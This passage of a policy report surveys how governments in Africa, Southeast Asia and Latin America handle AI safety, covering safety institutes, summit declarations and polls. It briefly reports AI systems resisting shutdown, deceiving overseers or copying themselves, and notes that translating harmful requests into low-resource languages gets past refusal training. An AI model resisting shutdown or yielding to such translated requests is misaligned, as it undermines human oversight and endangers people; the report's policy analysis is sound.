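- **Armed conflict:** foreign powers supply autonomous weapons to warring factions, much as outside states now stand accused of sending drones to Sudan. AI could also guide people through making biological weapons.
- **Authoritarian rule:** surveillance becomes cheap and continuous, and AI carries out orders that a soldier might refuse on grounds of conscience. Weak courts and underfunded civil society groups offer little protection.
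- **Manipulation:** systems that know a great deal about their users and talk like friends can steer what they believe.
- **Culture:** developers train models mostly on Western data and adjust them to the preferences of people who may share Western assumptions, and the whole world then uses the result.
- **Mass death:** a misaligned system pursues the wrong goal, resists shutdown and gathers resources, in the worst case until humanity is extinct.

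Abungu and colleagues also say national rules would not be enough, because people can get around a ban on an online model with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run it may be in another country. They knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society. So they want these governments to act while companies are still developing the systems, by appointing experts on highly capable AI, covering it in national policies, and forming coalitions to press the companies and Western governments.

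Abungu and colleagues make their strongest case on risks that depend on local conditions. An American regulator has little reason to check how a police force in Kampala uses a model, so Uganda can't leave the matter to the United States. Misalignment endangers every country, but the remedy is mostly up to developers. If national rules can do so little about it, a small ministry may ask why it should spend time on the problem. Abungu and colleagues rely on coalitions to answer this, but they don't show that a coalition would change what a laboratory does. An earlier paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), addresses the question directly and argues that countries that do not lead in AI can still affect how the world governs catastrophic risk.

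A report by the youth organisation Encode Justice (2025), with contributors from eight countries in the Global South, adds the more practical argument that companies can move risky activities to countries that stay outside the rules. On that view, a government with no frontier laboratory still matters because one could move there.

### Distrust of the people giving the warning

Some African researchers object that rich countries decide what counts as AI safety. Segun and colleagues, most of whom are African, warn that influential states are focusing on technical safety, so global rules may overlook the social and economic effects to which Africa is more exposed. They call the activities of American and Chinese companies on the continent "something of a digital land grab" and say Africa's history gives it every reason to focus on sovereignty. Okolo and Raji also object to Western influence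 on AI rules.

A blunter version of the argument is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, or gives rich countries an excuse to keep the best models and chips to themselves. Neither group of researchers goes that far, but the suspicion has some basis. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members gave up the right to build any.

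Researchers in Latin America have complained more about dependence on systems designed elsewhere than about warnings of extinction. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026), a review of earlier research, lists existential risk among Western concerns and associates Africa with colonial history and fear of technological dependency. The review is weak evidence of what people in these regions fear, because it can only include questions that earlier researchers asked.

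People in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were more likely to trust China than the United States to regulate AI, according to a Pew poll described by The National (2025), although trust in China was low across the 25 countries as a whole. At a Russia-Africa summit in October 2026, Abiy called for technological sovereignty and said African institutions should decide how AI tools use their data, while inviting Russian universities to work with Ethiopia's new AI university, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026). His idea of sovereignty seems to allow foreign partners as long as Ethiopia chooses them.

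Abungu and colleagues use the colonial argument to support concern about catastrophic risk. They write that mass deaths in the Global South would be particularly unjust if the technology that caused them came from richer countries and mainly benefited them. Extinction would also violate the duty of care for future generations that many ethnic communities in these countries recognise. Segun and colleagues, who are far more critical of the global agenda, also accept alignment and remote catastrophic risks as part of AI safety. Their agreement helps answer sceptics who could object that a Canadian think tank published Abungu's paper and that Abungu is affiliated with a Cambridge centre on existential risk. Segun and colleagues object that the agenda is too narrow, and adding jobs and elections to it would address much of that objection.

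In its one clause on existential risks, the African Union asks its Commission to lead Africa's part in the debate. This is further evidence that its member governments do not reject the subject outright, since they would hardly have made that request if they considered it a Western trick.

### What vendors sell

Technology companies make money when governments and firms adopt AI. A cloud provider, for example, earns more when a ministry moves its records online, but earns nothing when the ministry spends a year studying loss of control over AI. Khanal and colleagues describe more generally how large firms influence the choice of problems. ICTworks' *How African Governments Can Create Effective Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2025), a guest article that draws on a study of Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda, warns that AI policies could mainly serve large technology companies and political interests.

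Much of what a leader hears about AI can come from companies, as Anwar's schedule for July 2026 shows. On 1 July he gave the keynote at the opening of a development centre for Ant International, a payments company, and called for workers to be trained faster (Bernama, *Anwar Urges Swifter Action To Prepare Malaysians For AI-driven Future*, 2026). On 9 July he watched two government agencies sign an agreement with IBM (2026) to explore "Sovereign AI" and quantum computing. On 28 July, at the launch of AI Malaysia Berhad, he said that Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Huawei and Ericsson had found that Malaysian graduates needed stronger skills.

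Prime ministers open offices because offices bring jobs, but Anwar was already emphasizing opportunity in December 2024, when he launched Malaysia's National AI Office. He said that industrial revolutions "initially sparked anxiety" but ended up creating more opportunities (The Star, 2024). He has also supported regional work on safety. At the October 2025 ASEAN summit, he spoke of a shared responsibility to make sure technology serves humanity, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025).

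Enthusiasm for AI can also be home-grown. The Global Center on AI Governance, where several of Segun's co-authors work, studied technology policy in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia with an American research lab. It concluded that governance in these countries reflects a wish across Africa to use technology for development. Companies may therefore have more influence over what governments do about a risk than over how enthusiastic governments are about AI.

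### What the public thinks

Governments might be following their voters. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned.

| Country | More excited | More concerned | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| South Africa | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Kenya | 17% | 31% | 43% |
| Indonesia | 14% | 32% | 49% |
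| Mexico | 13% | 35% | 47% |
| Argentina | 13% | 39% | 41% |
| Brazil | 10% | 48% | 37% |
| Median of all 25 | 16% | 34% | 42% |

The medians are from IT-Online's report on the survey. Concern exceeds excitement in all seven countries, narrowly in Nigeria and by the most in Brazil, so an "enthusiastic" strategy does not simply reflect public opinion.

Other polls suggest much more enthusiasm for AI in the same regions. In the Ipsos (2026) AI survey, 76% of Indonesians and 77% of Thais said AI products and services excited them, though 61% of Thais were also nervous. In Malaysia, 70% saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 55% globally, 44% in Western Europe and 38% in the United States, according to Malay Mail (2026). Zhang and Johnson report that, in the Public First poll, the net share of people who expected AI to improve society was highest in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil.

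Much of the difference between the Pew and Ipsos results comes from the questions. Pew made people weigh excitement against concern, whereas Ipsos let them report both. Brazilians can dislike AI in their daily lives and still expect it to help the country. The samples matter too, since Ipsos surveyed 500 Malaysians online, leaving out anyone without internet access. Ipsos cautions against simply sorting countries into excited emerging economies and nervous established ones. It found that people in Indonesia, Thailand, South Africa and Colombia worry most about environmental collapse, yet are even more likely than others to think that progress in AI outweighs its harms.

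Abungu and colleagues expected manipulation to be worse in poorer countries partly because people there trust AI more. The Ipsos results also qualify this argument, since 76% of Indonesians and 72% of Malaysians said they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. People who trust AI most of the time could say the same, but these users seem less naive than Abungu and colleagues assumed.

The best survey series for Latin America is about jobs. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) analyses answers from more than 48,000 people in 16 countries, collected in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023. Fear of losing work to AI peaked in 2018, probably because the pollsters changed the question and the media paid more attention, but it remained widespread. Education and political ideology were the most consistent predictors of this fear. Governments in the region have therefore had years of evidence that voters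 worry about their jobs. None of these surveys covered officials' views, and most of the questions are too general to show what people think about catastrophic risk.

### Telling the explanations apart

The five explanations lead to different expectations, and researchers could check most of them.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce resources | A ministry does more on safety after it gets money or staff | Budgets before and after a grant |
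| Visibility | Rules follow soon after a local incident | Dates of incidents and bills |
| Division of labour | Diplomats support strict rules for foreign developers, even if national policy is silent | Instructions to delegations |
| Distrust | Officials accept a warning from a scientist in their region more readily than the same warning from an American | Experiments that vary the messenger |
| Business influence | Duties disappear from a text after companies comment on it | Successive drafts and company submissions |

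Interviews with the people who drafted the strategies would help, but they would probably favour the explanations officials are comfortable giving. An official can easily say that the ministry was short of money, but few will say that a supplier talked them out of a safety rule or that they never thought about the subject. Chua and colleagues' roundtables in Southeast Asia are the closest thing to such interviews.

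Malaysia's AI governance bill was open for public consultation in July, GovInsider reported. If the promised rule on AI that avoids shutdown is still in the version that reaches parliament, the lack of visible victims can't have been much of an obstacle to it. If the rule is cut back, the companies' submissions would show whether they asked for the change, provided the ministry publishes them.

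## AI safety institutes and networks in the three regions

On 28 July 2026 Malaysia launched, at the same event, an AI safety institute and a five-year plan to spread AI through its economy. Nine months earlier, Southeast Asian leaders had agreed to set up a regional AI safety network. Governments that put opportunity first are still creating safety bodies, although this priority may affect which dangers those bodies look for and how much they can do about them.

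| Body | Stage | What "safety" covers | Companies' role | Catastrophic or alignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia AI Safety Institute | Launched July 2026, still in development that November | Testing, evaluation methods and standards for many sectors | Partners | Supports a planned law on AI that avoids shutdown |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Declared October 2025 | Misinformation, fraud, cross-border harm | Partners | Only through ASEAN's guide on generative AI |
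| African AI Safety Institute | Proposed August 2025 | Technical, social, environmental and existential harm | Undecided | Yes, in the proposers' definition |
| Brazil's data protection authority | Would gain a role under the pending AI bill | Effects on fundamental rights | Developers test their own models | Partly, through "systemic risk" |

### Malaysia's institute

The Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe) is part of AI Malaysia Berhad, the state corporation that coordinates the action plan. According to MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026), the corporation's task is to speed up adoption and the institute's is to build public trust in AI. GovInsider reports that the action plan also presents safeguards as a way to win public and investor confidence.

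A ministry focused on growth can easily accept trust as a reason for safety, because people avoid technology they distrust. But when an institute finds a serious fault in a popular product, public trust will fall, at least for a while. If ministers judge MY-AISafe by how much Malaysians trust AI, its staff will have a reason to keep such findings quiet.

In November 2026 Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind, told parliament that the government was still developing the institute. According to Xinhua, it would research, test and assess AI risks, and write evaluation methods and safety standards for any sector that needs them. Malaysia had already started on standards in March, when the Digital Ministry launched a project to turn its 2024 ethics guidelines into technical requirements, according to Twentytwo13's *How Malaysia is building the ‘trust infrastructure’ for AI*.

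The official announcements give no staff numbers, budget or legal powers for MY-AISafe, so it is unclear whether it could make a company hand over a system for testing. It seems to be an adviser, since GovInsider reports that it will lend technical expertise to regulators and to organisations that use AI. A central AI authority and existing sectoral bodies would enforce the planned AI Governance Bill, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a Malaysian law firm. Even as an adviser, MY-AISafe could have a lot of influence if its tests are the basis for the authority's decisions.

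MY-AISafe will probably test deployed systems before it tests frontier models. Its launch description concerns the risks of adopting AI, and the planned law has a similar focus. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) explains that the government's consultation paper describes an AI system as the "actual operative system" through which AI works in practice. That description clearly covers a bank's chatbot, but it less clearly covers the large model behind the chatbot, which runs on a developer's servers in another country.

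One danger that Gobind wants the law to address comes from the model itself. In October, the minister warned parliament that AI might avoid being shut down. According to Astro Awani, his warning was based on a report by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Developers look for this behaviour by giving a model a task in a simulated workplace, letting it learn that somebody plans to switch it off, and recording what it does. Malaysian testers could run similar experiments through a paid account or on any downloadable model. They would need the developer's cooperation to look inside a closed model or test it before release.

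Anthropic's research helped put alignment risk into a Malaysian budget debate, which suggests that business does not always keep such risks out of policy. It also shows how much Malaysia depends on what developers choose to publish, since Gobind might have had nothing to cite if Anthropic had kept its results private.

Singapore has its own safety institute but also works with companies on frontier models. On 12 June 2026 it signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways of testing them (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). The agreement followed worldwide concern about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them without human help. Microsoft sells frontier models, so it has an interest in which tests become standard. But a small state would struggle to build Microsoft's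 expertise alone, and could be left with no frontier testing if it refused all help from companies.

Official statements on MY-AISafe mention industry only as one of the groups it will work with, alongside universities and government agencies, and don't say whether companies will pay for any of its work. In November, Prime Minister Anwar said that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI is developed or governed, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). Under that position, companies could still advise or sponsor the institute. The best evidence of its independence would be a published test with results unfavorable to a large supplier.

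### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on the network, known as ASEAN AI SAFE, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The declaration begins with the members' shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI, and then mentions reducing the risks (ASEAN, 2025). The network was the region's main safety project, but Malaysia, which proposed it and chaired ASEAN that year, had listed it among its "Priority Economic Deliverables", according to MyDIGITAL.

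Members of the ASEAN AI Safety Network agreed to share knowledge, coordinate research and help one another develop safeguards. Participation is voluntary and the arrangement is not binding on governments, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The network will support two existing groups of officials, one on general digital policy and the other on AI governance. The declaration left ministers to settle the operating rules and funding later.

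ASEAN's usual dislike of binding rules doesn't fully explain the weak terms. In November 2026 its members signed a digital economy agreement, which ASEAN's secretary-general had described in July as "legally-binding and region-wide" (Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). Governments in the region are therefore willing to bind themselves on digital trade, but they have not done so on AI safety. One possible reason is the framing of AI as an opportunity. Another is that trade officials have decades of practice writing enforceable commitments, while researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe.

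Progress since the declaration has been slow. In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed it, and Gobind announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports. The US-ASEAN Business Council had expected the headquarters to open in Malaysia early in 2026, with a governing council of senior ASEAN officials. By July the network had still not been formally established, and Kao said only that members would do this "within this year". Six months is not a long delay for an organisation that works by consensus.

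The declaration mentions misinformation, fraud, cross-border harm and the uneven technical capacity of member states. Catastrophic and alignment risks come in indirectly, through the texts that MyDIGITAL lists as guidance for the network. One listed text, ASEAN's guide on generative AI, covers these risks, but another, ASEAN's responsible AI roadmap, leaves them out of its priorities. A secretariat could cite either, so its first work programme will be a better indication of its remit than the declaration.

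At the July meeting in Shanghai, Kao said there was a shared consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". Taken literally, this would rule out building superhuman AI, a far stricter position than anything in ASEAN's guides. A phrase in a speech is weak evidence of policy, and Kao may have meant only that people should stay in charge. Still, a member state that wanted the network to work on loss of control could quote the phrase. Two months before the declaration, Chua and colleagues had recommended that ASEAN members cooperate more on managing catastrophic risks.

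Companies have no announced seats on the governing council, so they take part as partners. MyDIGITAL expects "industry leaders" to help with training, research and knowledge sharing. The declaration also names civil society as a partner, which CADE considers a defined role. Neither kind of partner appears to have a vote under the published plans, but companies can more easily afford to send staff to every meeting than civil society groups can.

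Business had closer ties to the network's design than to its formal control. The Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution led the feasibility study and consulted member states. The centre is hosted by a state agency but belongs to a worldwide network run by the World Economic Forum, whose members include many large companies. Two days after ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration, the centre and the forum presented the safety network at a joint summit on industrial innovation, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia and WEF Drive ASEAN's Next Leap in AI Governance* (2025). A photograph in GovInsider's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* shows a Microsoft regional vice president for legal affairs at the summit, beside Gobind and the ministry's senior officials.

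This is good evidence that companies had access but weak evidence that they shaped the terms, since ASEAN's earlier AI guides were voluntary too. The funding decision may matter more, because if member states pay too little to employ testers, the secretariat will have to ask foreign governments or companies for money and computing power.

### Proposals for an African institute

Segun and colleagues found in August 2025 that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. The plans they describe were all still proposals, though a government could have opened an institute or office since. The closest bodies were computer security incident response teams, which know how to handle cyberattacks. Judging whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice takes different skills.

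Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI Safety Institute as part of a five-point plan. The plan also includes policies that protect the people most vulnerable to AI's economic and social effects, public education about AI, an annual African Union forum on safety and security, and an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages. They define AI safety to include security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential harms. An institute with that remit could work on catastrophic and alignment risks, but it would have to decide how many of its few staff to assign to them.

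Another proposal, by Joanna Wiaterek, Cecil Abungu and Chinasa Okolo, is for a regional safety taskforce under the Africa AI Council. This would be quicker to set up because the council already exists, but business holds a third of the council's seats. The African Union's planned centre of excellence on AI safety could host the taskforce instead. The centre would answer to governments, which have their own reasons to avoid some subjects, such as police use of facial recognition.

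One of Segun's co-authors works at Qhala, the firm that does much of the Africa AI Council's staff work, so at least one person there has publicly supported a safety institute. That may help the idea more than another seat on the council would.

A single institute for Africa makes sense for some kinds of testing. A model's ability to find software vulnerabilities doesn't depend on where it is tested, so 54 governments would waste money by each testing it, and they could often rely on results from London or Singapore. Results from tests of how a model behaves with its users are much harder to reuse in another country.

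### Why tests made elsewhere may not hold in Africa

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training works unevenly across languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of research on languages with little available training text, reports that safety training mainly helps in languages that were common in a model's initial training data. English test results can therefore be misleading about a model's safety in Hausa.

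Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested whether models refuse harmful requests in West African languages, including Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The models refused less often in these languages than in English. Faruna warns that a model documented as 90% safe in English may be only 45–65% safe in West African languages. Hospitals, courts and governments in Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal are already adopting frontier models, so the people affected would include patients and litigants.

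The gap also matters for catastrophic risk, because someone in Europe who wants help with a weapon can translate the request into a language where safeguards are weaker. The answers may also be less accurate in that language, which would limit the danger, but developers can't assume this. Testing in African languages is therefore useful even to countries with no speakers of them, and an African institute can offer it in return for access to models.

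Translating a foreign test helps, but the test still covers only the harms its designers chose. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines who controlled each part of the work in three testing projects with African participants.

| Project | What African participants did | What others controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Joint test in several languages | Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers | Singapore supplied the test instruments |
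| Joint test of AI agents | Kenya contributed tasks on fraud and phishing | Harm categories, scoring and analysis |
| Uhura, a test of truthfulness and safety | The African research community Masakhane designed it | OpenAI and Anthropic controlled access to their models |

The international network of AI safety institutes ran both joint tests. In the first, Kenyan reviewers found that models sometimes added a disclaimer in Kiswahili and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A reviewer who checked only for a warning would have passed those answers. But the Kenyan reviewers had to report the problem under categories that others had chosen, and their finding didn't lead to a Kenyan list of things to test next.

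Kenya's fraud and phishing tasks were the only ones in the three projects that tested risks drawn from African settings. They make sense in a country where many people pay by phone. A test designer in a rich country might have left them out or written them around email and credit cards. This example supports local testing better than the language results do, because developers could fix weak refusals in Kiswahili with more training data but would not know to fix a risk that the tests leave out.

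Uhura's designers were African, but the project still depended on companies. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. The designers could test the OpenAI and Anthropic models only by sending questions and reading the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research finding that this kind of access is not enough to rigorously test many safety-critical properties.

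A company can stop giving testers free credits, and its terms of use can limit what they do. The credits aren't evidence that OpenAI influenced the results, and a university team with little money would be foolish to refuse them. An African institute with its own budget wouldn't depend on free credits. Lifting limits in the terms of use would probably require an agreement with the developer, which a group of governments is more likely to get than a team of volunteers.

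Three projects are a small sample, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats African teams' lack of control as a matter of who owns the instruments and infrastructure. Shared instruments also have advantages, because Kenya and Singapore can compare results if they use the same test, and a test used only in Kenya would put less pressure on a developer. Kenya could get much of what it needs by having a say in the common test before the work begins.

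### Latin America's nearest equivalent

Segun and colleagues list AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada as results of the 2023 Bletchley summit. None is in Latin America. The list is short and dates from August 2025, so it doesn't rule out that a government in the region has opened one since.

Brazil's closest equivalent to an AI safety institute is its data protection authority, ANPD. Under the Senate's version of the AI bill, ANPD would coordinate the bodies that enforce the law. Developers would test their own models, and "safety" would mean protecting fundamental rights.

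If the Chamber of Deputies passes the bill in this form, Brazil's ANPD would have legal powers, but its staff's main experience is in privacy. A privacy lawyer can see that a developer hasn't filed a report on weapons misuse, but probably can't tell whether the tests in a filed report were any good. Malaysia has the opposite problem, since MY-AISafe is supposed to have testers but has no announced legal powers.

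Brazil could deal with this without a new institute by having ANPD commission tests from universities, although ANPD would still need funding and access to the models.

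## Taking part in global AI safety governance

Governments that put opportunity first at home have still taken part in international talks on AI safety, at least formally. Chile, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda have signed a declaration at each of the four global AI summits since 2023. But signing requires little of a government, and the later declarations were much less about safety than the earlier ones.

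### Four summits

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the 28 countries and the EU represented there agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They also recognised problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent".

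In Seoul in May 2024, governments signed two main texts, both in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten national leaders and the EU signed a short declaration, and Singapore was the only signatory from the three regions. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative signed a longer statement with much more about severe risks, including models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Seven emerging economies signed this statement (Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda), and so accepted a far fuller account of catastrophic and alignment risk than the African Union's single clause on the subject.

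France named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The statement that 58 states signed is mostly about access to AI, innovation, jobs and energy (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signers commended the two earlier summits and promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity, but did not mention weapons or loss of control. In *AI Action Summit*, Krishnamurthy (2025) reported that the meeting sidelined discussion of AI risks.

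India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summit's declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) covers seven subjects, including skills, access, energy use and science. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not use the word "safety". In the passage on secure and trusted AI, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Fortune (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

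| Summit | Title | States that signed | Africa | Southeast Asia | Latin America and Caribbean | Catastrophic or alignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Named |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | AI Seoul Summit | 27 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Described in detail |
| Paris, 2025 | AI Action Summit | 58 | 7 | 4 | 4 | Absent |
| New Delhi, 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 90 | 12 | 5 | 13 | Absent |

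The table leaves out New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley declaration a year late, and organisations such as the EU. After the summit, India's count for the New Delhi declaration rose from 88 countries and organisations on 21 February to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92 entries, two of which are the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

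The three regions made up 29% of the signing states at Bletchley, 30% in Seoul, 26% in Paris and 33% in New Delhi. The wording on catastrophic risk disappeared in Paris, when their share was lowest, so it is hard to attribute its removal to a growing bloc of emerging economies. India co-chaired the Paris summit and had its own reasons to want access on the agenda, but France hosted it, and the French president was asking the EU to simplify its AI rules to attract investors.

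The international network of AI safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reports that the network changed its name to reflect a "re-focus" of its priorities. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only emerging economy among them, so rich governments were mostly responsible for this change too. The members still test advanced models, so the new name is weak evidence of what they do.

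### The participation record

The next table covers 16 emerging economies. The expert panel consists of government nominees who advise Bengio and colleagues on the International AI Safety Report. A dash in the last column means that the table's sources list no further role, though there may have been one.

| Country | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris 2025 | New Delhi | Expert panel | Other roles |
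|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |
| Malaysia | No | No | No | No | No | Proposed ASEAN's safety network |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, named after July 2025 | — |
| Thailand | No | No | Yes | No | No | Co-hosted a UNESCO forum on AI ethics |
| Vietnam | No | No | No | No | No | — |
| Ethiopia | No | No | No | Yes | No | Founding signatory of a China-based AI body |
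| Ghana | No | No | No | No | No | — |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Member of NAAIMES |
| Morocco | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Backs the foundation Current AI |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Backs Current AI |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | No | No | Signed a 2026 call for control of frontier AI |
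| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founding signatory of the China-based body |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hosted a regional ethics summit; backs Current AI |
| Mexico | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helped draft the Council of Europe's AI convention |
| Uruguay | No | No | Yes | No | No | Hosted a regional ethics summit; helped draft the convention |

A government can attend an AI summit without signing its declaration. About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*, and more than two dozen of them seem not to have signed. New Zealand was on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees at Bletchley but did not join the declaration until October 2024. A government can also sign without attending, as Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala may have done when they joined the New Delhi declaration days after its release.

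The signatures are a poor guide to what a government does at home. Malaysia has signed none of the four, but its digital minister has promised a law to deal with AI systems that avoid being shut down, and the country proposed ASEAN's safety network. Vietnam has also signed none, but it has a binding AI law. Rwanda has signed all four and has only a non-binding strategy.

Fewer emerging economies have chaired meetings or paid for joint work. None of the four global summits took place in the three regions, although Rwanda, Chile and Uruguay hosted regional ones. Most of the recorded funding is for access to AI. The encyclopedia article *AI Action Summit* lists Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria among the governments that backed Current AI, a foundation for open datasets and software, at the Paris summit, alongside companies such as Google and Salesforce. France contributed 400 million dollars.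 The article doesn't give the African or Chilean contributions, and "backing" may mean only political support.

Singapore does much more of the organising. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, it co-chaired the council meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD (OECD, *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India*, 2026). It also announced there that it would host a second international scientific exchange on AI safety, according to a factsheet from its digital ministry, *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Staff at Singapore's safety institute can also write the papers that such meetings discuss.

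### Kenya as a worked example

Kenya has the fullest record of the 16, and looking at each kind of participation separately gives a better idea of how much influence Kenya has.

Kenya has signed all four summit texts. In Seoul its minister accepted that governments should promote outside evaluation of dangerous frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". No company in Kenya builds such models, so this commitment currently requires no action there. The ministers also recognised a role in managing the risks of frontier models deployed and used in their countries, which does apply to Kenya.

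Kenya also gets invitations that most African governments do not. According to Brookings, France included Kenya, India, South Korea and Brazil as partner countries in the G7's 2026 AI discussions. Kenya did not chair any of these meetings.

On funding, Kenya is one of Current AI's backers, though that money, if there was any, went to public datasets and tools.

Kenya has contributed most by providing people. Mary Kerema, a deputy director in the ICT ministry, is Kenya's nominee to Bengio's panel, according to the UK government. Philip Thigo, an adviser to the Kenyan government, sat on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Kenyan reviewers also annotated the Kiswahili answers in one of the network's joint tests.

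Kenya's membership of NAAIMES is unusual. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network at the Seoul summit, and it first met in San Francisco that November. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) identified Italy and Germany as potential members because they had signed the leaders' statement on safety science, but neither was among the first members. Kenya had not signed the statement, and Segun and colleagues found no dedicated safety institute anywhere in Africa as late as August 2025, so Kenya must have joined because someone wanted an African member.

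Membership of the network does not give Kenya an equal part in its work. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, members published papers on open problems in testing. Britain coordinates the network, and its AI Security Institute described three of the papers in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They came from Singapore, Canada and France. The French paper is about what evaluators should do when they are short of money, computing power and staff, a subject to which Kenyan testers could have contributed a good deal.

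Kenya's commitments do not tie it to one camp either. It belongs to a network of mostly Western testing bodies, and in July 2026 it was also a founding signatory of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to The Asset. WAICO is based in Shanghai and aims, among other things, to reduce inequalities in access to AI, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). A government that wants both investment and a say in the rules has good reason to join as many of these bodies as it can.

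### The African postures beside the record

Iluobe and Selvan sorted the speeches of ten African governments into three postures. Governance advocates stress ethics and regulation, development champions stress growth, and strategic balancers combine the two. The table lists each country's posture and how many of the four summit texts it signed.

| Posture | Countries and summit texts signed |
|---|---|
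| Governance advocate | Kenya 4, Morocco 2, South Africa 1 |
| Strategic balancer | Rwanda 4, Nigeria 3, Ghana 0 |
| Development champion | Ethiopia 1, Côte d'Ivoire 0, Uganda 0, Zambia 0 |

The four development champions match best, with one signature between them out of a possible 16. The other six governments have 14 out of a possible 24.

The advocates as a group have seven signatures, and so do the balancers. South Africa, an advocate, signed only in Paris, while Rwanda, a balancer, signed everything. Ghana discusses risk as much as Rwanda does, by Iluobe and Selvan's scores, but has signed nothing.

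Invitations explain much of the pattern. Britain invited 30 nations to Bletchley, including only three of these ten: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Those three account for 11 of the 15 signatures. None is a development champion, but a random choice of three from the ten would also exclude all four champions about one time in six. Taking part could also have influenced how governments frame AI risk. The speeches date from 2023 to 2026, so ministers who went to Bletchley may have talked more about safety afterwards.

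### Whether the framing keeps countries away

None of the four development champions signed at Bletchley or Seoul. If enthusiasm for AI had kept them out of safety talks, they should still have signed in Paris and New Delhi, where the texts were about access and growth. Only Ethiopia signed either text, in New Delhi. Côte d'Ivoire, Uganda and Zambia did not sign even the declaration that best fits their speeches, so something other than a dislike of safety must explain this.

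African governments also readily sign declarations from summits held closer to home. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence after the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. Only 12 African states signed in New Delhi. The Kigali summit's theme was economic opportunity for Africa's workforce, and its declaration came with a proposed 60 billion dollar fund. This suggests that framing AI as an opportunity attracts governments to talks about it, although it doesn't show that they would have come to discuss loss of control.

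### Whether they move the agenda

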